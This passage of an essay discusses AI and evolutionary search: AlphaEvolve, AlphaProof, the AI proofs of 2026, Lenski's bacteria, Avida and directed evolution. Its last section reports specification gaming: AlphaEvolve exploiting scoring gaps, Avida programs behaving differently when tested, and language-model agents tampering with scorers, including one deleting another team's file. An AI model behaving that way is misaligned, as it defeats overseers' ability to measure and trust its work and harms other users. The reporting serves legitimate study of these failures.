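points, for every *p* that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For *p* = 13, that is 697 points out of 2,197. The best earlier result had the same first two terms and a less precise remainder, so the improvement is slight. A second AI system, Deep Think, wrote a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, turned it into a form that a computer could check.

In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's set was largely the same as one in a published paper. Nobody had given AlphaEvolve the paper, but it may have been in the language model's training data, so the system could have either rediscovered the set or reproduced it from that data.

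A small hint helped AlphaEvolve considerably on a related problem, constructing *Nikodym sets*. Such a set contains, for every point in the space, all of some line through that point, except perhaps the point itself. In two dimensions, when the number of coordinate values *q* is a perfect square, people already knew how to leave out about *q*<sup>3/2</sup> of the *q*² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only some multiple of *q* log *q*. For *q* = 10,201, *q*<sup>3/2</sup> is about 1,030,000 and *q* log *q* is about 94,000. When the researchers told it that *q*<sup>3/2</sup> was possible, without explaining how, AlphaEvolve soon got close to that number and eventually matched it. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve proposed a complicated construction, which the researchers simplified by hand into one that beat the previous record.

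Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when used by an expert in the problem than by a non-expert. It also exploited gaps in the scoring. For example, if a function had to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checked only certain points, the search could find one that was negative between them. The researchers concluded that AlphaEvolve was good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to find, but was probably the wrong tool for problems that needed a deep new insight.

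The human work may also have taken more than the few hours of preparation. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions.

### How much the evolutionary loop contributes

These results could be due to the evolutionary loop, the language model or the people who set up the problem. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested this by comparing ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. *Independent sampling* generates many programs with a language model and keeps the best. *Sequential sampling* also gives the model a random selection of its earlier programs that ran, without favouring high scorers. Each method had a budget of $20 for each of nine problems. AlphaEvolve's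 published results, which probably cost much more, are included for comparison.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
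| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. Human choices made a larger difference. On the uncertainty inequality, every method lowered the previous record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. ShinkaEvolve reached its best known circle packing in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one of three with minimal hints.

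Selection may still be important. Many of the programs run their own numerical search, which uses the score thousands of times, so much of the selection happens inside them. The kissing number problem is also a clear exception. It asks for the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve improved the record from 592 to 593, while the simpler methods fell far short. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve did worse on this problem, and on matrix multiplication, when it had to restart from the same program each time. Building on earlier attempts therefore seems to help with some hard problems, even if elaborate ways of choosing among those attempts often don't.

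Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, analysed 121 runs of four such agents on 16 tasks. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the added lines of code were identical to lines deleted earlier. The most common change was adjusting numerical settings, although structural changes were more likely to raise the score. The researchers also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned only their numerical settings, using 24 tests for each program. This matched or beat the best score of the whole run in 13 of 15 cases, so the later stages of evolution were often an inefficient way to tune numerical settings.

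Pelleriti and colleagues also repeated the prompts that had led to 36 breakthroughs. The new programs typically reached 76 per cent of the original score, which they take as a sign that the gains are broadly reproducible. That interpretation seems generous for mathematical records, where a new record may differ from the old one only in the fourth digit. None of the 121 runs used AlphaEvolve, and each lasted only 100 steps, so longer searches may behave differently.

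The evidence suggests that the language model and the formulation of the problem usually matter more than the details of the search loop. This fits the third position, since the model and the formulation determine which solutions the search can reach. It also means that people contributed much to many of these discoveries, even when they could not predict the answer.

### Learning from a proof checker

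AlphaEvolve can find an object, but it can't prove that no better one exists. A proof must cover every case, so a score on examples isn't enough, but a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. The user enters a command called a *tactic*, and Lean either rejects it or shows what remains to be proved. To prove that *n*² + *n* is always even, for example, a tactic might split the task into one case for even *n* and one for odd *n*. The proof is complete when nothing remains to be proved.

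This makes proving a theorem rather like a one-player game, and DeepMind's AlphaProof learned it much as AlphaZero learned chess. A neural network, first trained on human-written code, mathematics and formal proofs, suggests tactics and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be. A tree search then tries the promising tactics. When Lean accepts a complete proof, training makes the network more likely to suggest the tactics that led to it.

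AlphaProof also needed problems at the right level. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations were inaccurate, but they were still useful practice because the program could try to prove or disprove them. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants of each one and trained on those, which gave it some successes to learn from. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, and together with a geometry program it reached the silver-medal standard. It took up to three days on a problem, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six.

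Silver and Sutton's worry about prejudgement doesn't apply to proofs checked in Lean, because Lean accepts any valid proof, however strange. But people chose or wrote the original problems, and Lean can't determine whether a theorem is interesting.

### The proofs of 2026

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the speed of a flow that starts out smooth can become infinite in a finite time. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows. Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof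 in 88 hours. If they all worked throughout, that is about a century of continuous work by one agent.

On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem in the theory of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns the *determinant* and the *permanent*, two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. For a 2×2 grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Both have *n*! terms for an *n*×*n* grid, which is over 3.6 million when *n* is 10. The determinant can be computed in roughly *n*³ steps, but the new proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. Complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs come with Lean versions.

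A search like AlphaEvolve's could not have produced this result. Proving that no shortcut exists requires ruling out every possible method, which no number of failed attempts can do.

An internal OpenAI model then disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, in six papers dated December 4. The conjecture said that any four-dimensional space that can be matched continuously with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere can also be matched with it smoothly, without creases. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that the model constructed "exotic" spheres, for which no smooth match exists, and that the main result has a proof in Lean. The disproof required finding such a sphere and proving that no possible way of matching it is smooth.

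These results are strong evidence of performance and novelty, because specialists had worked on all three problems for decades without solving them. The results also show that Georgiev and colleagues' doubts about deep problems applied to AlphaEvolve and not to AI systems in general.

### Who should get the credit

The systems relied on people much more than AlphaGo Zero did. They had learned from human mathematics, and people had posed the problems, defined the concepts and built Lean. It is harder to tell how much of a particular proof came from existing human ideas.

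The dispute over Navier–Stokes shows why. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been using AI models to prove closely related results. They built on several years of work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had constructed blowups with rougher outside forces. According to *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026), Buckmaster and Alpöge say that their work, done partly with OpenAI's coding tool Codex, may have influenced OpenAI's result without credit. Buckmaster also says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished progress. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies any connection with other research. The company also says that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

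Outsiders can't settle this dispute without records of what the model learned from and what OpenAI's staff told its agents. Even a rumour could matter, since AlphaEvolve improved greatly in the Nikodym experiment once it was told that a better answer existed. The dispute also covers only one of many sources the model may have drawn on. Even if OpenAI is entirely right, its model could have learned from the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

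The proofs count against one version of Silver and Sutton's "echo chamber" argument, because systems that learned largely from human writing proved theorems that no human had. Silver and Sutton could fairly reply that their argument was about imitation alone, and that these systems also had a checker. A better test of independence from human ideas would be to train a model only on mathematics that predates an important idea and see whether it finds that idea with a checker's help.

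### Solving and understanding

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, whereas mathematicians treat solving them as a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Voss reports that they also criticised the companies for putting speed ahead of verifying results, giving credit and passing on understanding between researchers.

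The statement describes a familiar weakness of search, which is that it finds whatever scores well. Lean accepts any valid proof, whether or not anyone can learn from it. Buckmaster and Alpöge had this problem with their AI-written proof for a related set of fluid equations. Lean confirmed the proof before they could make it readable, and they then spent weeks trying to understand it.

An unreadable proof is still useful because mathematicians know that the result is true and can look for a better argument. Dumas and colleagues similarly looked for structure in AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method. They showed that its 48 terms fall into two families, one of 16 and one of 32, and that symmetries can generate each family from a single term. AlphaEvolve did not need to identify this structure to find the method.

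## What biological evolution shows about search without a designer

In all the searches for devices, algorithms and proofs, people chose the problem, decided how to score candidates and built whatever generated them. Biological evolution didn't need anyone to do these things. Organisms copy themselves with occasional errors, some copies leave more offspring than others, and errors that help organisms reproduce become more common. This process produced eyes, immune systems and human brains long before anyone understood it.

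### Orgel's rule

Biologists like to quote Orgel's second rule, "Evolution is cleverer than you are." The National Academy of Sciences (2024) describes Leslie Orgel as a theoretical chemist who also did lasting work on the origins of life. Today in Science History's *Leslie Eleazer Orgel Quotes* takes the wording from a 2013 Royal Society memoir. The rule makes a fairly narrow point, which Econlib's *efficiently inefficient* explains as a warning to people who can't see how some feature could have evolved. Their failure is a lack of imagination, not evidence that the feature didn't evolve.

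John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued more broadly that because mutations are random, "adaptive design solutions are not precluded by the finite intelligence of any engineer". Ashby made the same argument about chess, where the test is checkmate rather than survival. A reader quotes the passage in a comment on *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, an essay in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) is much more critical of evolution. Even he grants that some of evolution's products are impressive beside the best human technology. For example, nobody can build a butterfly-sized machine that copies itself.

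So a search with no insight can produce things that engineers can't. It is harder to tell from the resulting organisms how easily this happens and under what conditions, because most of their ancestors left no trace. Experiments help answer both questions.

### The citrate mutation

In February 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day, someone in his laboratory moves one per cent of each culture to a fresh flask with a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, which takes between six and seven generations. Every 500 generations the team freezes a sample that it can later revive.

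All twelve populations got better at growing on glucose, and by generation 20,000 they grew about 70 per cent faster than their ancestor. The flasks also contain plenty of citrate, another possible food, but *E. coli* can't normally take it in when oxygen is present. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that cells in one population evolved to use citrate after 15 years, and that no other population had done so after 30.

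The bacteria already had a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene was active only without oxygen. The decisive mutation was a simple copying error that duplicated a stretch of DNA and put a second copy of the gene next to a control sequence that works when oxygen is present.

Yet this took more than 30,000 generations, and by then nearly every possible change to a single DNA letter had occurred many times. Either the duplication was extremely rare, or it needed some earlier mutation to be useful. *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* describes a relevant thought experiment by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined replaying the tape of life and expected a radically different result.

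Biologists can run the experiment with frozen bacteria. In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski restarted the citrate population from many points in its history, in more than 3,000 separate cultures. If the delay had only been a wait for one rare mutation, early samples should have produced citrate users as often as late ones. Seventeen cultures produced them, all started from bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. This is usually called *historical contingency*. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* applies the term to mutations that are beneficial only because of others that came before. The earlier mutations must have spread by chance or for some reason other than their later usefulness for citrate.

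Leon and colleagues conclude that the innovation also depended on the lineage keeping its potential to adapt until competition subsided. A cell that can use citrate only slightly is presumably at risk of being outcompeted by neighbours that are still getting much better at growing on glucose.

The delay also depended on how strongly conditions in the flasks favoured citrate use. In 2016 a group at the University of Idaho kept *E. coli* for longer with citrate as the only food left, and isolated 46 citrate-using mutants, some after as few as 12 generations. Lenski's experiment therefore shows that a search can miss something valuable for decades when the first step towards it brings little reward, not that the ability is nearly out of reach for *E. coli*.

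Other inventions seem to depend less on history. According to *Evolution*, a paper that defends the predictability of evolution, the rotating motors that drive the tails of bacteria and archaea, the two main groups of simple single-celled organisms, evolved separately.

### Why the simpler steps have to pay

The citrate mutation reused a part that already existed. Darwin thought that complex organs such as the eye also evolved this way, through many intermediate forms that were each useful for something. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) could examine every ancestor of a computer program, which nobody can do for an eye. They used Avida, software in which a population of 3,600 small programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. The original program could only copy itself.

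A program ran faster if it could also perform any of nine logic functions on 32-digit binary numbers. The hardest was EQU, which takes two numbers and outputs 1 wherever their digits match and 0 wherever they differ. The programs had only one logic instruction, *nand*, which outputs 0 if both digits are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five nands, properly connected by other instructions. The reward doubled with each nand a function needed, so the simplest functions doubled a program's speed and EQU multiplied it by 32.

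| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the bottom row tested more genomes than those in the top row, about 21.5 million each compared with 12.2 million. But there are about 5.6 × 10<sup>70</sup> possible genomes of the original length, and a typical program that evolved EQU needed 28 instructions to perform it. Without rewards for simpler functions, the search got no feedback on partial progress toward EQU.

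In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the EQU function appeared after 111 steps, counting only the generations in which an offspring differed from its parent. EQU depended on 35 instructions, 22 of which were also needed for simpler functions. A single mutation completed the mechanism, whose other parts were already in place.

Of the 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program to perform EQU, the program could no longer perform EQU. A method that kept only improvements would have discarded the program that led to EQU. EQU also evolved by many routes, since each of the simpler functions was missing from at least one of the programs that gave rise to it.

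Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that could grow out of other useful ones. They reply that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. That is a good defence of the theory, but people did choose Avida's rewards, and rewarding nine functions on a rising scale gave the search helpful intermediate steps. Nobody arranges such steps in nature, where organs that have no useful intermediate forms are unlikely ever to evolve. The organs we admire are the ones that happened to have useful intermediate forms, so we can learn little from them about how common such forms are.

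### Directed evolution

Biochemists can use the same process to improve enzymes they don't know how to design. An enzyme is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a shape that speeds up a chemical reaction. In the 1980s Frances Arnold, a chemical engineer at Caltech, tried to redesign enzymes by working out which amino acids to change. Each position can hold any of 20 kinds, and nobody could predict the effects of changes well enough to choose the right ones. She gave up what she later called a "somewhat arrogant approach" and turned to random mutation and selection. That work won her a share of the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

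One of Frances Arnold's early successes, published with Keqin Chen in 1993, involved subtilisin E, an enzyme that breaks down proteins. It works well in water but very badly in the solvent dimethylformamide. Chen and Arnold made random changes to the enzyme's gene, let bacteria produce the resulting enzymes, tested them in the solvent, and made further random changes to the genes of the best ones. They began with a version that already had four helpful changes and added six more in three rounds. The final enzyme was 256 times as efficient as the natural one in 60 per cent dimethylformamide.

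Subtilisin E has 275 amino acids, so there are 5,225 ways to change one of them and about 3.5 × 10<sup>30</sup> ways to change ten at once. Chen and Arnold could find ten helpful changes because adding a few at a time improved the enzyme. If all ten had contributed equally, each would have made the enzyme about 1.7 times as efficient, a large enough difference to detect.

Search has also improved enzymes that people designed. In 2008 David Baker's group at the University of Washington used a computer to design enzymes for a reaction that no known natural enzyme had evolved to speed up. Directed evolution then made one of the designs more than 200 times as efficient. In 2016 Arnold's group improved a bacterial protein that had a weak ability to form carbon-silicon bonds, which no known organism makes. The improved protein carried out more than 15 times as many reactions per molecule as the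 best catalysts chemists had made.

The enzymes were new, and they also outperformed the available human-designed alternatives. People still chose the starting enzyme, the reaction and the test. Researchers in Arnold's field say that you get what you screen for, and Thompson found the same with circuits that came to rely on the quirks of one chip.

### No foresight

Natural selection acts on how many offspring an organism leaves now, so it can't favour a change for what it will make possible later. This has produced some strange designs, such as the left recurrent laryngeal nerve, which connects the brain to the voice box. The nerve runs down the neck into the chest, loops under the main artery from the heart, and comes back up. In a giraffe the detour is more than four metres long, although the nerve passes close to the voice box on its way down. In fish, the corresponding nerve takes a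 fairly direct route past the same artery to the gills. As necks grew longer and the heart moved further from the head, lengthening the nerve slightly was always a smaller change than rerouting it.

The retina is another common example. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay from the same series as Yudkowsky's, mentions it as something a human engineer would not have built backward. The nerve fibres lie in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave the eye through a hole, which causes a blind spot. Econlib points out, however, that a feature that looks inefficient may still be an efficient response to the constraints under which it evolved, which is another way to read Orgel's rule. But an octopus has a similar eye with the fibres behind the light-sensitive cells, so such an eye doesn't have to have a blind spot.

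Selection can also get stuck at a *local optimum*, a design that any small change would make worse even though much better designs exist. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, explain how much this depends on interactions between genes. They use a standard model in which a population starts with a random genome and accumulates beneficial mutations until no single mutation would improve the genome.

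If every DNA letter affects fitness separately, the population always reaches the best possible genome, after changing about three-quarters of its letters. If the effect of every letter depends on all the others, it stops after about

ln(3*L* − 1)

beneficial mutations, where *L* is the number of letters. For a bacterium with 5 million letters, that is only about 17, or roughly one letter in 300,000. Almost all of the genome is then still random, even though changing any letter would do harm.

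Real organisms must lie between these extremes. Peck and Waxman say that interactions between genes are everywhere, but evolution has clearly taken far more than 17 steps. This suggests that most letters interact strongly with only a few others. The designs evolution has reached are therefore evidence about the problems it faced as well as about its method. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, under which a search's success depends on how well it suits its problems.

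### Slow, but it works

Yudkowsky wants people to admire evolution for working at all, and he uses two standard formulas to show how inefficient it is. Suppose a mutation gives its carriers 1 + *s* times as many children as others have, in a population of *N*. Then

probability of spreading to everyone ≈ 2*s*

generations needed to spread ≈ 2 ln(*N*) / *s*

A mutation that gives a 3 per cent advantage, which is large for a mutation, has only a 6 per cent chance of spreading. Otherwise, it dies out by chance while it is still rare. If it does spread, it takes about 768 generations to do so in a population of 100,000.

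A useful mutation may take longer to appear than to spread. With a million individuals and one copying error per hundred million DNA letters, a particular change turns up about once in a hundred generations. But one that goes on to spread would take about 1,700 generations on average to appear, and another 900 or so to reach everyone. In a species with 25-year generations, one improvement would therefore take about 65,000 years.

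Adaptations with several parts take longer to evolve. If gene B helps only when gene A is present, selection hardly favours B until A is common, so they tend to spread one after the other. A programmer can design a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Yudkowsky also notes that people can copy each other's inventions, while foxes gain nothing from a useful adaptation that evolves in snakes.

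These calculations are sound, but they describe one mutation in a fairly small population. Many mutations can spread at the same time, and a population of bacteria can be so large that each possible mutation occurs every few days. Readers of the essay argued similarly that, for machines, 768 rounds of testing for a 3 per cent improvement may be well worth it if each round takes few resources. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that evolutionary algorithms were useless for designing anything longer than about 37 lines of code. That was reasonable in 2007, but AlphaEvolve and similar systems have since made that claim outdated by letting a language model propose the changes.

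### How fast selection gains information

Several biologists and physicists have tried to calculate how much information selection adds to a whole genome in each generation. *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961) measured genetic information by how unlikely a genome would be to arise by chance. If selection spreads a gene variant from one in a thousand individuals to all of them, the gain is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

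The population pays for this gain through individuals that die early or fail to reproduce. J. B. S. Haldane had shown that the total number of these losses doesn't depend on the strength of selection, because weak selection only spreads them over more generations. As *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) explains, Kimura realised that Haldane's cost is the same thing as the information gained. This gives a rate of

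*H* = *L*<sub>e</sub> / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 *L*<sub>e</sub>

bits per generation, where *L*<sub>e</sub> is the loss of reproduction, on a logarithmic scale, while better variants replace worse ones. Kimura estimated *L*<sub>e</sub> at 0.199, a loss of about 18 per cent, by assuming that evolution keeps the combined cost of harmful mutations and adaptation as low as possible. The rate is then 0.29 bits. Over the 500 million years since the beginning of the Cambrian period, he put the total at around 10<sup>8</sup> bits, which would fit in about 12 megabytes.

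Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar limit that he first derived in 1995. If each pair of parents has *n* offspring, of which two on average survive to replace them, a species can gain at most about log₂(*n*/2) bits per generation. With four offspring, that is 1 bit. Worden counts only information that shows up in an organism's body or behaviour, and he expects less than 1 bit per generation to go to the brain. At 20 years per generation, evolution could have added no more than 100,000 bits of design, or about 12 kilobytes, to the human brain during the two million years in which it expanded.

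The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, every letter of the genome is either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good letters. The population doubles each generation, and only the fitter half survives. If variation comes from mutation alone, the population gains up to about 1 bit per generation. If each child also gets a mixture of its parents' genes (recombination), the population can gain about √*G* bits per generation, where *G* is the length of the genome in bits. For a genome of 10<sup>8</sup> bits, that is about 10,000 bits.

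Selection can make faster progress with recombination than with copying alone. In a population with random genomes of 10,000 letters, individuals have 5,000 good letters on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and the fitter half average about 40 more than the whole generation. If these survivors only copy themselves, their offspring vary less than the previous generation, and further progress soon depends on new mutations. Recombination restores the variation by combining good letters from different parents, so selection can gain nearly as much in the next generation.

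Worden calls MacKay's additive fitness absurd. An eye or a chain of chemical reactions works only if all its parts do, so he thinks fitness is more like a product than a sum. This objection is serious where one missing part ruins everything, but a product doesn't by itself change MacKay's result. If every good letter multiplied fitness by 1.01, the half of the population with the most good letters would still be the fittest, so the same individuals would survive. Worden has a stronger objection, that a count of good letters doesn't measure information. Going from 50 to 50.4 per cent good letters, the first generation's gain in the example, narrows down the genome by only about half a bit. A generation gains much more information later, about 55 bits once three-quarters of the letters are good.

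Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They define information as the difference between the outcomes that selection makes likely and those that would be likely without it. In one generation, it can grow by at most

*k* · *N* · *C*

bits. Here *N* is the population size, and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents. *C* measures how unequally individuals reproduce. If half the population has all the offspring, *C* is 1 bit, so the limit for a million sexual organisms is 2 million bits per generation.

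That is an upper limit, and populations under strong selection stay far below it. If only the carriers of a new variant could reproduce, it would spread to the whole population in a single generation, but this would use one unit of *C* for every bit gained. Weak selection only shifts the odds in a variant's favor, and it can gain up to *N* bits per unit of *C*. Kimura and Worden got stricter limits because their models left out chance.

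| Estimate | Bits gained per generation | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura | 0.29 | Selection works without chance, at a cost of about 18% of reproduction |
| Worden | At most 1, with four offspring per pair | Only visible traits count, and chance plays no part |
| MacKay, mutation only | Up to about 1 | Each letter adds separately to fitness |
| MacKay, with recombination | About 10,000, for a genome of 10<sup>8</sup> bits | The same |
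| Hledík and colleagues | At most *k* · *N* · *C* | Holds for several standard models of evolution |

Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* puts the maximum for mammals at 1 bit per generation, with or without sexual reproduction. The newer proof shows that this can't be a general law, though it may still be roughly right for organs whose parts are useful only in combination. Nobody has measured the rate in a wild population, so the true figure for animals could lie almost anywhere between Kimura's and MacKay's estimates.

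### Comparison with machine search

In 1950 Turing compared an experimenter's changes to a learning machine with mutations, and the experimenter's judgement with natural selection. He called the survival of the fittest "a slow method for measuring advantages" and thought an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. The experimenter also isn't limited to random mutations, because after finding the cause of a weakness, they can often think of a change that would fix it.

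The experiments mostly support his view. Citrate use took more than 30,000 generations to evolve in Lenski's flasks, but only 12 in some cultures where researchers had arranged the conditions to favour it. Arnold's enzymes improved greatly in a few rounds because she could measure one property directly instead of waiting for it to affect an organism's survival. But letting the experimenter choose the mutations is risky, because a person who screens out unpromising ones will sometimes discard one that is harmful at first but would have led to a larger gain later.

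If evolution is so inefficient, its success must owe a lot to scale. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the computation needed to repeat the evolution of human intelligence. She assumed that about 10<sup>21</sup> animals with nerve cells were alive at any time over a billion years, most of them no more complex than tiny worms, and that each nervous system performed about 10,000 operations a second. That gives a total of roughly 10<sup>41</sup> operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest AI training run up to 2025 used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is about 200 trillion times fewer.

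The estimate could be too low, because it counts activity in the animals' nervous systems but leaves out their environment, which a machine search might have to simulate. It could also be far too high, because evolution wasn't directed at intelligence and used very little information from each life. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, stresses the second point. The animals of one generation go through billions of learning steps between them, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. Only differences in how many offspring they left affect the next generation's genes. By contrast, a language model in its first stage of training is corrected on every token and keeps what it learns. Pope concludes that evolution is a poor guide to how AI training will go. This means we can't infer from evolution's slowness that machines will learn slowly, or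 from its success that a blind search of feasible size will succeed.

Human intelligence proves that a search without insight can produce minds, but it is weak evidence about how much luck that takes. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that only a planet where intelligence evolved would have anyone on it to ask how likely that was. If intelligence evolves on only one suitable planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet will still find that it evolved there. This argument is weaker for abilities that evolved several times, such as seeing with a lens.

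Evolution also had an advantage that no machine search has in full. Its environment was the real world, which nobody had to build and which had no programming errors to exploit. That environment included other organisms, so the problems became harder as the solutions improved. As foxes got better at catching rabbits, rabbits got better at escaping, much like opponents in self-play. Survival was also the test itself, so there was no designer's goal for the test to misrepresent. The drawback is that nobody could choose the result. A breeder or engineer who wants a particular result has to devise a test for it, and that test can be wrong.

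Evolution supports independence more strongly than the other two senses of "exceed". AlphaGo Zero was trained without human games, but people gave it the rules, the network and the learning method. Evolution needed chemistry that allowed molecules to copy themselves and feedback from the physical world, but no person supplied either. Evolution is also strong evidence of novelty, since it had no human ideas to repeat, and biologists are still working out the mechanisms of many of its products.

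Whether evolution or human engineers perform better depends on the task. Yudkowsky lists wheels, steel, rockets and nuclear power plants among the things people do far better, while a human engineer still can't match a butterfly's ability to reproduce. He adds that people have been accumulating this kind of knowledge for only about four hundred years, and the balance moves further in their favour every decade.

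## Whether the gains extend to tasks without an exact score

The most successful machine searches had a test almost as direct as survival is for organisms. The rules of Go determine the winner, the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and a computer can count the multiplications in an algorithm. These tests also took little enough computation for a program to learn from millions of attempts.

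Most human work has no exact score. No program can determine whether a history of the French Revolution is good, or whether a scientist has picked a promising question. A designer who wants a machine to learn such a task can measure a proxy for the goal, ask people to judge the results, or wait to see what happens in the world.

### Scores that miss the point

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected stories from researchers whose evolutionary algorithms had surprised them. Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for moving fast, hoping they would evolve limbs or a snake-like wriggle. Some instead became tall and rigid, and picked up speed by falling over. Another system, GenProg, was used to repair a faulty sorting program, with a test that checked that the output contained nothing out of order. The repaired program passed the test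 by returning an empty list every time.

In the software Avida, small programs copy themselves and compete. Charles Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the inputs of the test environment and stop copying there, while copying quickly everywhere else.

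The same collection also includes a welcome surprise. A team searching for ways that a six-legged robot could walk with damaged legs asked for gaits in which the feet touched the ground as little as possible. The researchers assumed that zero contact was impossible, but the search found a gait in which the robot turned upside down and walked on its elbows. This gait and the empty list both scored well, so the search treated them the same way. Only a person who knew the purpose of the score could tell that the gait was a discovery and the empty list was a cheat.

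Language model agents, which take many steps on a computer to complete a task, also exploit scores. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each model's share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports the full range of results in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

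| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The margins of error are wide, but far too narrow to explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table. One Anthropic model, for example, has a rate of 4.1 per cent, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

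That difference is the best reason to think this kind of learning isn't hopeless, even though models exploit scores. If training on rewards made cheating unavoidable, the strongest models should cheat most, and they don't. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. But CyberScoop reports that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its ability, and that the institute's researchers blame developers' training methods.

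However, a measured rate of cheating can be low because some cheating went undetected. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that people and AI judges both miss cheating, and instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when they are used. This gives a reliable count of cheating through the planted loopholes, but it doesn't count cheating through loopholes nobody knew about.

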